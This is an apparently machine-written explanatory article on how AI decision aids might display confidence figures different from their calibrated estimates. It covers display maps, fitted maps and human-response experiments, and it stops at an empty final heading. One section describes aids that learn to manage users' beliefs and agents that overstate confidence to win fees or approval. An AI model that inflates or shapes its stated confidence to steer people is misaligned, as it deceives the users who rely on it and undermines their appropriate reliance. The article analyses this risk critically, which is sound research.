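# Fixed and learned ways of choosing the confidence an AI decision aid displays

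## Why a decision aid might show a number other than its own estimate

An AI decision aid is a program that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. A doctor might use one to judge whether a treatment will help, or a bank to predict whether a customer will default on a loan. No aid is always right, so designers typically attach a confidence figure to each recommendation to help the person decide how much to rely on it. The obvious choice is the aid's own best estimate of its chance of being right, but some researchers have asked whether a different figure would serve people better.

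*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which a person decides whether a city photograph comes from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Suppose she picks Chicago. The screen then shows the AI's answer, New York, with a confidence of 70% and a pointer on a coloured bar, and she makes her final choice. Suppose also that the designer has good reason to think that she ignores any answer shown with less than 80% confidence, and that she would do better to take this one into account. The designer could then get her to use the answer by displaying a higher figure than the AI's own estimate of 70%.

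### The measures

A calibrated estimate is a probability that matches frequency. In the example that Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through, a model has a confidence of 0.7 on ten inputs. It is calibrated at that level if it gets seven of them right, and miscalibrated if it gets only four. The displayed confidence is the number or wording about certainty that the person sees, and it need not equal the calibrated estimate. (Theorists of incentives use the word differently. For Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, a report is calibrated when it equals the reporter's own probability. The two senses agree for a truthful reporter and come apart for a strategic one. Someone reading a screen needs the frequency sense.)

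Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. One sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

If an aid shows 90% on fifty photographs and gets forty right, and shows 60% on another fifty and gets thirty right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. A low ECE does not guarantee that the displayed confidence is useful. In Pavlovic's example, a model is given ten pictures, seven of them cats, and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for every picture, so it cannot help anyone tell an easy picture from a hard one.

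A display map is a fixed function from the calibrated estimate to the displayed confidence, the same for every case and user. Many display maps are straight lines when probability is rescaled to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. A map that doubles the log-odds turns 70% into 84% and 90% into 99%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

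A proper scoring rule gives forecasts their best average score when they equal the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to 1950. Its penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both average 0.25. The squaring matters because with the plain gap as the penalty, a forecast of 70% would average 0.42 and one of 100% only 0.30, which would reward exaggeration.

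Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. It is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Suppose she first disagrees with the AI on ten photographs, and the AI is right on seven. If she switches to its answer every time, she over-relies on three. If she switches on five of the seven it got right and none of the three it got wrong, she under-relies on two. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have little faith in a system and still have to rely on it. They also point out that agreement with an AI is little evidence of reliance, since the person may already have held the same view.

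### How a calibrated number goes to waste

People misread probabilities. A 10% chance can feel like more than 10% and a 90% chance like less, a pattern that Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, count among the most robust findings in research on decisions. A common description of it is linear in log-odds. In the form given in *Dissecting Bayes*, a paper on how people estimate probabilities from samples, the log-odds of the perceived probability are

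γ × log-odds(p) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

where p₀ is a fixed point that people read correctly and γ sets how strongly they squeeze everything else towards it. With γ = 0.6 and p₀ = 50% (values chosen for illustration), a reader takes 90% as 79% and 10% as 21%. A designer who knew these values could run the formula backwards. To leave this reader believing 90%, the screen has to show about 97.5%. The ECE of the display gets worse and the reader's belief gets better, and this is probably the cleanest argument for showing something other than the estimate.

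The correction depends on γ staying constant. Tong and colleagues trace the distortion to two sources: a mental encoding of probability that is most precise near 0 and 1, and an expectation about which probabilities are common. That expectation changes with the probabilities people encounter, so a correction tuned on one mix of cases could be inaccurate on another.

A second difficulty is that people give too much weight to their own first answer, and they would do so even if they read every figure correctly. Psychologists call this egocentric advice discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved on average 37% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the description of the adviser was neutral, 32% when it suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. Someone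 who guesses 100 and hears 200 from a neutrally described adviser therefore typically ends up near 137. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several possible causes, including that people anchor on their first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Better information about the adviser may not solve the problem. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that the discounting persisted in people who had an explicit description of both their own abilities and the adviser's.

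*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models people who accept a recommendation when the AI is confident and check the case themselves when it is not. Someone with a cut-off at 80% would check the case whether the display showed 55% or 78%. That is sensible if the check is good, but on Li and colleagues' photographs, people working alone were right 65.1% of the time, so a person who replaces a 78% recommendation with her own judgement is probably giving up accuracy.

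All of these are failings of the reader. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a calibrated number can also defeat a rational reader, if she has a view of her own. An invented example gives the idea. An aid shows 40% for a hundred patients and 60% for another hundred, and those are the true rates at which treatment helps. In each hundred, the doctor is doubtful about half the patients and hopeful about the rest. The true rates within the four groups could be these:

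| | Aid shows 40% | Aid shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 45% | 35% |
| Doctor hopeful | 35% | 85% |

Each column averages to the displayed figure, so the aid is perfectly calibrated. Yet when the doctor is doubtful, the higher figure goes with a lower actual probability. If treatment is worthwhile above 40%, no policy that makes her readier to treat as confidence rises can get all four groups right. The theorem establishes that such situations exist, not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose computing the aid's confidence with the person's own confidence as an input. The figure then depends on the person using the aid, which no display map allows.

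### Four arrangements

If a decision aid may display a confidence other than its own estimate, its designer needs a method for choosing that number. Methods differ in how much the designer decides and how much an optimization procedure decides.

The least learned option is a hand-set map, a display map whose shape and parameters a designer chose. The designer might read the psychology research, decide to double the log-odds, and write that into the software. The aid would then display every 70% estimate as 84% for everyone.

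A fitted map is a fixed function whose parameters come from data. Fitting it requires a human-response model, which predicts what a person will believe or decide after seeing a given display. The designer searches for the parameters that lead to the best predicted decisions and then freezes them, after which the map runs exactly as a hand-set one does. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) fitted a two-parameter curve this way in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, but conceded that the result can mislead users.

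The next step is to run the human-response model while people use the aid and choose the displayed confidence separately for each case. If the woman has said she is certain the answer is Chicago, the model may predict that 70% won't change her answer but 88% will, so the aid would show 88%. A hesitant user with the same photograph might see 70%. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues for advisers of roughly this kind, which learn what a particular person will accept and offer advice that is accurate and persuasive enough to add value. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies the technique to the explanations people see instead of the confidence figure, and warns how easily third parties could use it to steer decisions.

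In the most learned arrangement, a model is trained to express confidence directly, and no separate formula is needed to turn an estimate into a display. A language model writes "almost certainly New York" or "70%", and training adjusts its parameters according to the reward that answer receives. The reward may not depend on readers at all. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models that state probabilities for news events and receive a proper score once the event resolves. The reward may instead depend on what a real or simulated reader does with the answer, and training then favours whatever wording produces the rewarded response. A trained system that chooses the displayed confidence itself, possibly differently for each case, is a confidence-shaping policy.

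### The worry, and a claim about where it applies

Belief management means raising one's score by changing what people believe, whether or not those beliefs become more accurate. An obvious way for a decision aid to do this is to change the confidence it displays. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that how confidently an AI phrases its response can change which side people take and how strongly they hold to it.

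Even a small incentive can distort the number an aid displays. Lovén and Tarkoma analyse a report that is rewarded for accuracy under a proper scoring rule and also brings a benefit if it wins approval. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the aid is again scored with the Brier penalty, and it gets a bonus of 0.05 whenever the person follows its advice, which she does when it displays 80% or more. Displaying 80% instead of 70% raises the expected penalty by 0.01 but earns the 0.05 bonus. With the same bonus, the aid would gain by raising any estimate between about 58% and 80% to 80%.

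A decision aid can come to show a number other than its own estimate without anyone intending it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that collects a fee each time a user hands it a task. They remark that such an objective "need not be malicious or explicitly designed", since developers commonly tune models on human feedback. In the two-round version of their game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, because a user who assumed honesty would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report. An agent that expected to fail could then report high confidence without harming its reputation.

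The worry that a decision aid will manage its users through the confidence it displays assumes a learner or a strategist, so it may seem to apply only to learned systems. A fixed function cannot learn to manage anyone. For example, a rule that doubles the log-odds of the aid's estimate keeps no record of what users did, and it would still turn 70% into 84% if they all began to discount its figures.

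*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if the room's heater were replaced with a cooler. A display map is not an agent by this definition either, for the same reason.

But the definition excludes more systems than the claim requires. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally doesn't adapt once it is frozen, so it generally isn't an agent either. A learned confidence-shaping policy would therefore count as harmless once its training stopped. They address this by including the process that created the system. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its creation process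 together are an agent.

A hand-set map is also chosen with human responses in mind, which is the first reason to doubt the claim. A designer who stretches log-odds because readers compress them would leave them alone if readers took the figures at face value. The designer's aim may not be the reader's accuracy, either. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out what a designer with its own goals should do when there is a fixed limit on expected calibration error. If those goals don't depend on how events turn out, the best predictor for the designer overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and stays calibrated in the middle. Feng and Tang derive this predictor by altering the output of a perfectly calibrated one, and a display map alters a predictor's output in the same way. The derivation requires the designer's goals and an assumption about how people will respond,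 but it doesn't require a system that learns.

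## Display maps set by a designer

With a hand-set map, the software applies the designer's fixed function to each estimate and displays the result. The designer's main options are to stretch or shrink the estimates, set a minimum for them, round them, or hide the low ones.

### The main shapes

Stretching and shrinking both follow a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds(display) = a + k × log-odds(estimate)

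The map pushes estimates away from 50% when k is above 1 and pulls them towards 50% when k is below 1. The constant a raises or lowers every estimate.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a map that stretches, although its curve is not exactly a straight line in log-odds. They started from prospect theory, an account of risky choice whose standard formula for the perceived probability is

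w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They took γ = 0.71 from a survey's estimate for Americans, derived an approximate inverse of the curve, and used it to stretch calibrated probabilities. In one task, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided on loan applications. People's decisions followed the predictions more closely when the aid displayed the stretched probabilities instead of the calibrated ones, though they did not report trusting it more. Calibration alone made almost no difference, even though it cut the ECE in the rain task from 0.089 to 0.008.

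A closer match between predictions and decisions does not mean the decisions were better. Part of the effect may also be arithmetic. Stretched figures vary more, which makes people's ratings vary more, so random scatter in the ratings weakens the correlation less.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a reason to shrink the confidence a program displays. In the experiment, 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with a program that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its raw probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate program. Another saw a calibrated version, made by stretching the raw probabilities in log-odds, and a third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast". When the novices later judged cells without the program, only those who had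 seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. All three groups had started out far too certain, and the cautious probabilities apparently made people less certain overall without teaching them which cells were hard to judge. The test came at the end of the same session and measured only unaided judgement, so it doesn't show which display would lead to better decisions while people are using the program.

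A floor raises every confidence estimate below a set minimum to that minimum. A designer who believes that people ignore anything below 80% could show 80% whenever the estimate is lower. People would then take an answer with an estimate of 78% seriously, but they would treat one with an estimate of 35% the same way.

Rounding replaces the estimate with the nearest of a few permitted values, or with a word. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the US National Weather Service gives its chance of rain in tenths. The blast and non-blast labels are an extreme case with only two bands.

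Some medical software hides low scores. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* describes a program from the Korean company Lunit that scores mammograms from 0 to 100% for signs of abnormality and shows any score under 10% only as "low". *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports that Lunit's program for chest X-rays marks a suspicious area and shows its score only if the score is above 15%, a threshold the company set. These scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, but the same rule would work on a probability estimate.

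Here is what five maps do to the same four estimates:

| Map | 4% | 12% | 62% | 68% | What a reader who knows the map can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the log-odds | 0.2% | 1.8% | 73% | 82% | Every estimate |
| Halve the log-odds | 17% | 27% | 56% | 59% | Every estimate |
| Floor at 20% | 20% | 20% | 62% | 68% | Estimates above 20% |
| Round to the nearest 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | Only the band |
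| Hide anything below 15% | blank | blank | 62% | 68% | Estimates of 15% or more |

### What a reader can recover

A map is invertible if it never gives two different estimates the same display. A reader who knows such a map can recover the estimate from the display. For example, if she knows that the aid doubles the log-odds, she can halve them to turn a displayed 73% back into 62%. She can also convert her decision threshold once instead of converting every display. If she wants to act on estimates above 65%, she can act on displays above 78% and make the same decisions.

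Rounding to the nearest 20% displays estimates of 62% and 68% both as 60%, so a reader with a cut-off at 65% cannot treat them differently, however well she understands the map. The best she can do is replace the displayed figure with the average for its band. Bickel and colleagues make a similar suggestion about National Weather Service forecasts, in which 40% seemed to cover everything from 40% to 50% and might be better read as 45%.

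The statistician David Blackwell gave a strict way to compare information of this kind. One set of calibrated probabilities is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker, whatever the stakes, would do at least as well with it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* applies this test to the novices' judgements after recalibrating them, because recalibration undoes any uniform stretch or shrink. Similarly, a reader who knows how a display stretches its estimates loses no information, but merging estimates can never help her and may leave her worse off.

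A reader who doesn't know the map may take the display at face value. If the estimate is 62%, doubling the log-odds then misleads her by 11 points, while rounding misleads her by only 2. An invertible map can therefore mislead her more than rounding does, even though it preserves all the information.

Screens usually show whole percentages, and this rounding gives some different estimates the same displayed value even when the formula itself is invertible. A map that doubles the log-odds shows every estimate above about 93.4% as 100%. A map that halves the log-odds merges estimates in the middle of the scale, so 61% and 62% both appear as 56%. With γ = 0.71, the approximation published in Nizri and colleagues gives slightly more than 100% for estimates between about 91% and 100%, including 100.7% for an estimate of 95%. Software that capped these results at 100% would merge them all.

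How much information rounding loses depends on how meaningful the finer steps were. CustomWeather, a commercial forecaster, gives the chance of rain in steps of one percentage point. Bickel and colleagues found that, in most cases, rain was more frequent after its forecasts of a given figure than after forecasts one point lower, so rounding to the nearest 10% would have lost information. Hiding values also loses information, and readers may guess the missing value wrongly. The National Weather Service displayed no figure for a 0% chance of rain and usually none for 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0% because they thought most users would do the same. Users who did would have mistaken some 10% chances for 0%.

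### A map that inverts perception

The linear formula for perceived probability can also be written with two separate numbers, b and w. A reader who sees a confidence c then perceives a probability whose log-odds are

b + w × log-odds(c)

Here b is her general readiness to trust the aid and w is her sensitivity to changes in the displayed figure. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes every figure at face value. Running this backwards gives the display d that makes her perceive the estimate p:

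log-odds(d) = (log-odds(p) − b) / w

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69 for people using an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether it was right. With these values, a person who sees 50% takes it to mean that the AI has about a 65% chance of being right.

To convey an estimate of 60%, the aid would display 43%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405. Subtracting 0.60 gives −0.195, and dividing that by 0.69 gives −0.282, which converts to a probability of 43%.

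It may look odd that the aid displays a figure below 50% when it is more likely right than wrong. It does so because this reader adds confidence of her own, which the map has to subtract. The map also has to stretch the figures, because she responds too weakly to differences between them. The display is lower than the estimate when the estimate is below about 87%, where the subtraction has the larger effect, and higher above that point, where the stretching does.

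Now suppose a second reader has b = 0 and w = 0.7. She is about as sensitive as the first reader but has no initial tendency to trust the aid. The table shows the correct display for each reader and what the second reader would believe if the designer used the wrong map or no map.

| Estimate | Display for b = 0.60, w = 0.69 | Display for b = 0, w = 0.7 | Second reader's belief if she sees the first reader's display | Second reader's belief if she sees the estimate |
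|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 64% | 45% | 57% |
| 80% | 76% | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 95% | 97% | 98.5% | 92% | 89% |

At 60%, giving the second reader the first reader's map is much worse than giving her no map. Her estimate would be 3 points too low without a map but is 15 points too low with this one, so she concludes that the aid is probably wrong when it is probably right. At 95%, the same map happens to help her because both readers need high figures raised.

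A display map shows every reader the same figure for a given estimate, so a map designed for the average reader may also suit a particular person poorly. In Li and Steyvers's estimates, b has an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and w varies even more. With w held at 0.69, the correct display for a 60% estimate is 63% for a reader whose b is one standard deviation below average and 25% for a reader whose b is one standard deviation above.

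For the same estimate of 60%, the approximation of the prospect theory curve that Nizri and colleagues used displays about 71%. The models behind these figures come from different tasks, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, but a designer still has to choose between 43%, 64% and 71%. The designer cannot tell from the aid's estimate which is right, because that depends on the reader. A hand-set map of this kind contains a human-response model, even if the model is only two numbers copied from a paper. Displaying the estimate unchanged does not entirely avoid the problem, since readers will then perceive it correctly only if b is 0 and w is 1.

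### The Weather Channel's chance of rain

Outside the laboratory, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with records of whether rain or other precipitation fell. The forecasts covered 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. The site gave a 20% chance of precipitation for the same day 4,930 times, and precipitation followed only 5.5% of the time. With that many forecasts, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The site's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

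The site also seemed to avoid 50%. Among its forecasts for eight days ahead, 95 gave a 50% chance and 4,082 gave 60%.

These measurements don't show why the figures were off. In *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), the statistician and writer Nate Silver argues that forecasters exaggerate small chances of rain to please viewers. People don't mind when a forecast of rain is followed by a fine day, he explains, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. In an extract from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver calls the bias deliberate and says the Weather Channel is willing to admit it. He quotes the company's Bruce Rose, who said that with no bias in the rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also describes the bias of commercial forecasters as deliberate exaggeration. ForecastWatch's founder, Eric Floehr,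 had discussed his own analysis of rain forecasts with Silver.

Bickel and Kim offered a more mundane explanation, that the bias could be a by-product of the company's forecasting tool. Forecasters adjusted the probabilities indirectly by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then looked for the smallest change in the underlying figures that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, and the program appeared to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. According to the conference version of their paper, the description of this procedure came from correspondence with Rose in December 2007, so Rose is a source for both explanations.

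The tool may have created the bias by accident, and the company may have had little reason to remove it if viewers preferred forecasts that overstated the chance of rain. But Rose's remark is about how unbiased forecasts would hurt the company. It doesn't describe anyone deciding to turn 5% into 20%. The evidence for that decision is mainly Silver's report of what the company would admit.

If the tool was responsible, the map behind the low figures was not invertible either, because it gave the same figure to days with different chances of rain. A regular visitor who had studied the record could have learned to read a same-day 20% as 5.5%, but this would have been right only on average, and no correction to the figure could have recovered each day's chance.

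The evidence of intent is better for the missing 50% forecasts. Bickel and colleagues state that the company deliberately avoided this figure because it believed people would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know. They object that precipitation occurred only about a fifth of the time, so a 50% forecast is a strong statement. The company's belief about how viewers would read the number is a very simple human-response model.

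How the company moved the figures is less clear. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes Silver as writing that commercial forecasters flip a coin and show either 60% or 40%, because 50% might seem "wishy-washy". A fair coin would produce about equal numbers of each, but Bickel and Kim's eight-day forecasts include 1,255 at 40% and 4,082 at 60%, so a coin toss can't be the whole explanation. These long-range figures came from the company's computer systems, and human forecasters rarely changed them.

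The Weather Channel's low forecasts looked much more accurate a few years later. Bickel and colleagues studied almost 13 million forecasts that three providers made between November 2008 and October 2010. Precipitation followed 17% of the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts in the table *TWC Southeast*, 18% in *TWC Central* and 16% in *TWC West*. The comparison isn't exact, because these tables cover forecasts from one to nine days ahead and the earlier 5.5% was for the same day. The gap at 50% remained, and Bickel and colleagues thought it came from policies the company could easily change.

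## Fitting a display map to human behaviour and freezing it

A fitted map's values come from data on how people respond. Vodrahalli and colleagues published one in 2022. They recorded how people used an AI's advice in four tasks, trained a human-response model on the records, and later tested the frozen map on new people.

### The data

The participants were US residents recruited online. There were four tasks, each with 32 questions that had two possible answers. In the art task, participants chose the period of a painting, and in the cities task, they chose the city shown in a photograph. In the sarcasm task, they judged whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, and in the census task, they guessed someone's income level from personal details such as age and education.

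Participants marked their answers on a sliding scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, with "unsure" in the middle. The AI's advice then appeared as a marker on the same scale, and participants could move their own marker. Confidence in right answers raised their pay, and confidence in wrong answers lowered it. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether any particular answer was right.

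| Task | Participants | Answers recorded | Share changed after advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 2,176 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 79 | 2,528 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 1,567 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Census | 50 | 1,600 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of an earlier group of people who had worked without advice, and presented the average as the AI's answer. They didn't use a machine-learning model because the question sets were too small to train one. Such an average is also usually less confident on harder questions, as a reasonable AI would be. Its ECE was 0.074, so it was roughly calibrated.

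### Predicting the response

Participants changed their answers only about half the time, so the human-response model has two stages. The activation stage predicts whether a person will move her answer by more than 3.5% of the scale, the width of the slider's handle. The integration stage predicts how far she will move it if she does.

This two-stage model comes from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), a study in which more than 1,100 people received identical advice labelled as coming either from an AI or from other people. The label affected how often people used the advice, but not how much they changed their answers once they did. People were more likely to change their answers when the advice was more confident, with the odds rising about 24% for an increase of one standard deviation. Their own confidence mattered more, since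 an increase of one standard deviation in it cut the odds by about 44%.

For the 2022 study, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network for each stage. Both networks use the same 12 inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agree, how good she thinks the AI is at the task, and details such as her age, sex and education. Given one case in which a person changed her answer and one in which she did not, the activation network rates a change as more likely in the first about 81% of the time. The integration network explains 73% of the variation in how far people moved, with a typical error of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. These results are for data not used in training.

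The activation network predicts that people change their answers most often when the advice is confident and wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and people are more likely to change an answer when the advice contradicting it is confident. Raising the displayed confidence everywhere will therefore also make the AI's mistakes more influential.

### The map and how the optimizer fits it

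Let A be the log-odds of the AI's advice, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The display map is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)))

where α and β are zero or more. This is the straight line in log-odds that a designer could also set by hand, with α as the multiplier and β as the constant, applied to the AI's confidence in its own answer. The sign(A) term ensures that the map never changes which answer the AI recommends. With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the estimate unchanged.

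With α = 1 and β = 1, the map raises the log-odds of a 60% estimate from 0.405 to 1.405, so the display shows about 80%. An estimate of 80% becomes about 92%. An estimate barely above 50% becomes about 73%, so an aid with this map would never show low confidence.

Nizri and colleagues set their map's one parameter by hand. As a next step, they suggest estimating it for the particular task or audience, which would make the map a fitted one.

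The fitting procedure repeats four steps over the recorded cases:

1. Put the AI's advice through g, with the current α and β, to get a displayed confidence.
2. Give that display to the human-response model. The activation network returns the probability p that the person changes her answer, and the integration network returns her new answer r₂ if she does.
3. Compute the expected loss, (1 − p) × L(r₁, y) + p × L(r₂, y). Here r₁ is her first answer, y is the correct answer, and L is the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gives to the correct answer.
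4. Work out how small changes in α and β would affect the loss, and adjust both to reduce it.

The last step is an application of the chain rule. If c is the displayed confidence, the expected loss changes with c at the rate

p′(c) × [L(r₂, y) − L(r₁, y)] + p(c) × dL(r₂, y)/dc

The part with p′(c) is the effect of making the person more likely to change her answer, and the part with p(c) is the effect of altering what she changes it to. Multiplying the sum by c(1 − c) gives the rate for β, and multiplying the rate for β by |A| gives the rate for α. The optimizer backpropagates through both networks to compute these rates but keeps their weights fixed. If it could change the weights, it could reduce the loss by altering the networks' predictions of how people behave instead of finding a better display.

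More confidence usually reduces the loss when the AI is right and increases it when the AI is wrong. Since α and β are the same for every case, the fit has to trade one against the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aid's estimate is 70% and a person leans 60–40 towards the other answer. If she sees 70%, she changes her answer with probability 0.4 and ends up giving the AI's answer 55%. If she sees 86%, which is what α = β = 1 makes of 70%, she changes with probability 0.6 and ends up giving it 65%. Her expected loss is then:

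| | Display shows 70% | Display shows 86% |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (7 cases in 10) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| AI is wrong (3 cases in 10) | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The exaggerated display does better on average but worse whenever the AI is wrong. If the AI were right in fewer than about 56% of these cases, the exaggeration would do more harm than good.

The fitted β was large, so the curve jumps at 50%. Vodrahalli and colleagues read the jump as a sign that advice is of little use to people until its confidence reaches a certain level. Stanford HAI's news article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) gives the example of a 70% estimate displayed as 80%. One of the researchers, James Zou, belongs to this university institute.

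According to the human-response model, the fitted map would raise final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues also altered the data to make the advice less or more accurate and refitted the map each time. The predicted gain was 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate. Because these simulations used the human-response model both to choose the map and to evaluate it, new participants were needed to reveal any error in the model.

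### The tests on people

For each task, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new participants in the United States and randomly assigned each to see either the original confidence or the fitted map's version. They left out the random noise they had added during data collection, which had made the advice less accurate. The advice was right on 90% of the art questions, 87% of the cities questions and 78% of the questions in the other two tasks.

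People's accuracy improved more with the altered advice than with the original in nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI puts the difference at about 2 to 6 points. As the simulations had predicted, the difference was larger in the art and cities tasks, where the advice was better.

The researchers then gave the same frozen map to participants in the United Kingdom, 50 for each of two tasks. It raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for art and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall, and raised the rate at which people changed their answers by about 14 points. With the US and UK data combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009), and the evidence for an increase in people's confidence in the right answer was much stronger (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹).

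The UK result is evidence that the map works on people outside the country where it was fitted. It is weaker evidence that the map works on other kinds of question, because the advice was most accurate on the art and cities tasks, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more often would have helped them.

A further experiment suggests that this is most of what the map did. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave the art task to another 100 people and compared four displays. Two showed the same confidence for every question. One put the AI's marker halfway from the middle of the scale to the end, and the other put it 95% of the way. These two displays showed people which answer the AI favoured but not how sure it was.

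| Display | Accuracy before and after advice | Gain, weighting all levels of initial confidence equally |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 69.0% → 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted map | 69.9% → 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always halfway | 63.2% → 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 95% of the way | 70.3% → 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The right-hand column corrects for differences between the groups' first answers. On that measure, a display that was always very confident did as well as the fitted map. The fitted map's family includes constant displays, since setting α to 0 makes the displayed confidence the same for every estimate. Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted map, because it led people to change their answers more often and so seemed useful to a wider range of people. With only 23 to 28 people per display, the experiment can't show that the two are equally good. But if the fitted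 map helped mainly by conveying uncertainty in a form people could use, a display with no information about uncertainty should have done clearly worse.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed a larger public dataset from the same four tasks, and their results show how much people could have gained by deferring to the AI. They measured how well people's final confidence separated the two possible answers, on a scale where 50% is chance, and compared it with the AI's confidence alone. People with advice scored 82.0% for art, against 86.7% for the AI alone, and 86.5% for sarcasm, against 89.9%. They scored higher than the AI only for cities, by 84.7% to 84.4%.

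### When exaggeration or understatement is optimal

Vodrahalli and colleagues also worked out some simple cases in which the best display differs from a calibrated estimate. They assume that a person either keeps her own answer or adopts the displayed one exactly, and that the designer knows when she will do each and how often each answer is right. The designer then picks the display with the lowest expected logistic loss.

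In one case, the person overvalues her own judgement and adopts the advice only if its displayed confidence exceeds hers by more than 10 points. Suppose she is 65% sure, and is right 65% of the time when she feels that sure, while the AI's calibrated estimate is 72%. She would ignore a display of 72%, even though the AI's estimate is better informed than hers. A display just above 75% gets her to adopt the advice and reduces her expected loss from 0.65 to 0.60, although the figure she adopts is slightly too high.

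The same adjustment does not help when the AI is nearly guessing. If she is 52% sure and the AI's estimate is 55%, the display would have to exceed 62% to move her. Moving her would slightly raise her expected loss, from 0.692 to 0.698, so the designer should display the estimate unchanged.

Understating the AI's confidence is optimal when the person is more accurate than she thinks. In another of their cases, people adopt whichever answer is more confident, and someone who is 80% sure of a particular answer is right 96% of the time. If the AI displayed its calibrated estimate of 85%, she would adopt its answer over her own, more reliable one. If it displays just under 80%, she keeps her own answer, and her expected loss falls from 0.42 to 0.28.

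These cases don't directly support the fitted map, because the optimal display in each depends on the person's first answer. The fitted map shows the same figure to the woman who undervalues the AI and the woman who undervalues herself, so it works well overall only if one kind of person is much more common.

### Limits of the evidence

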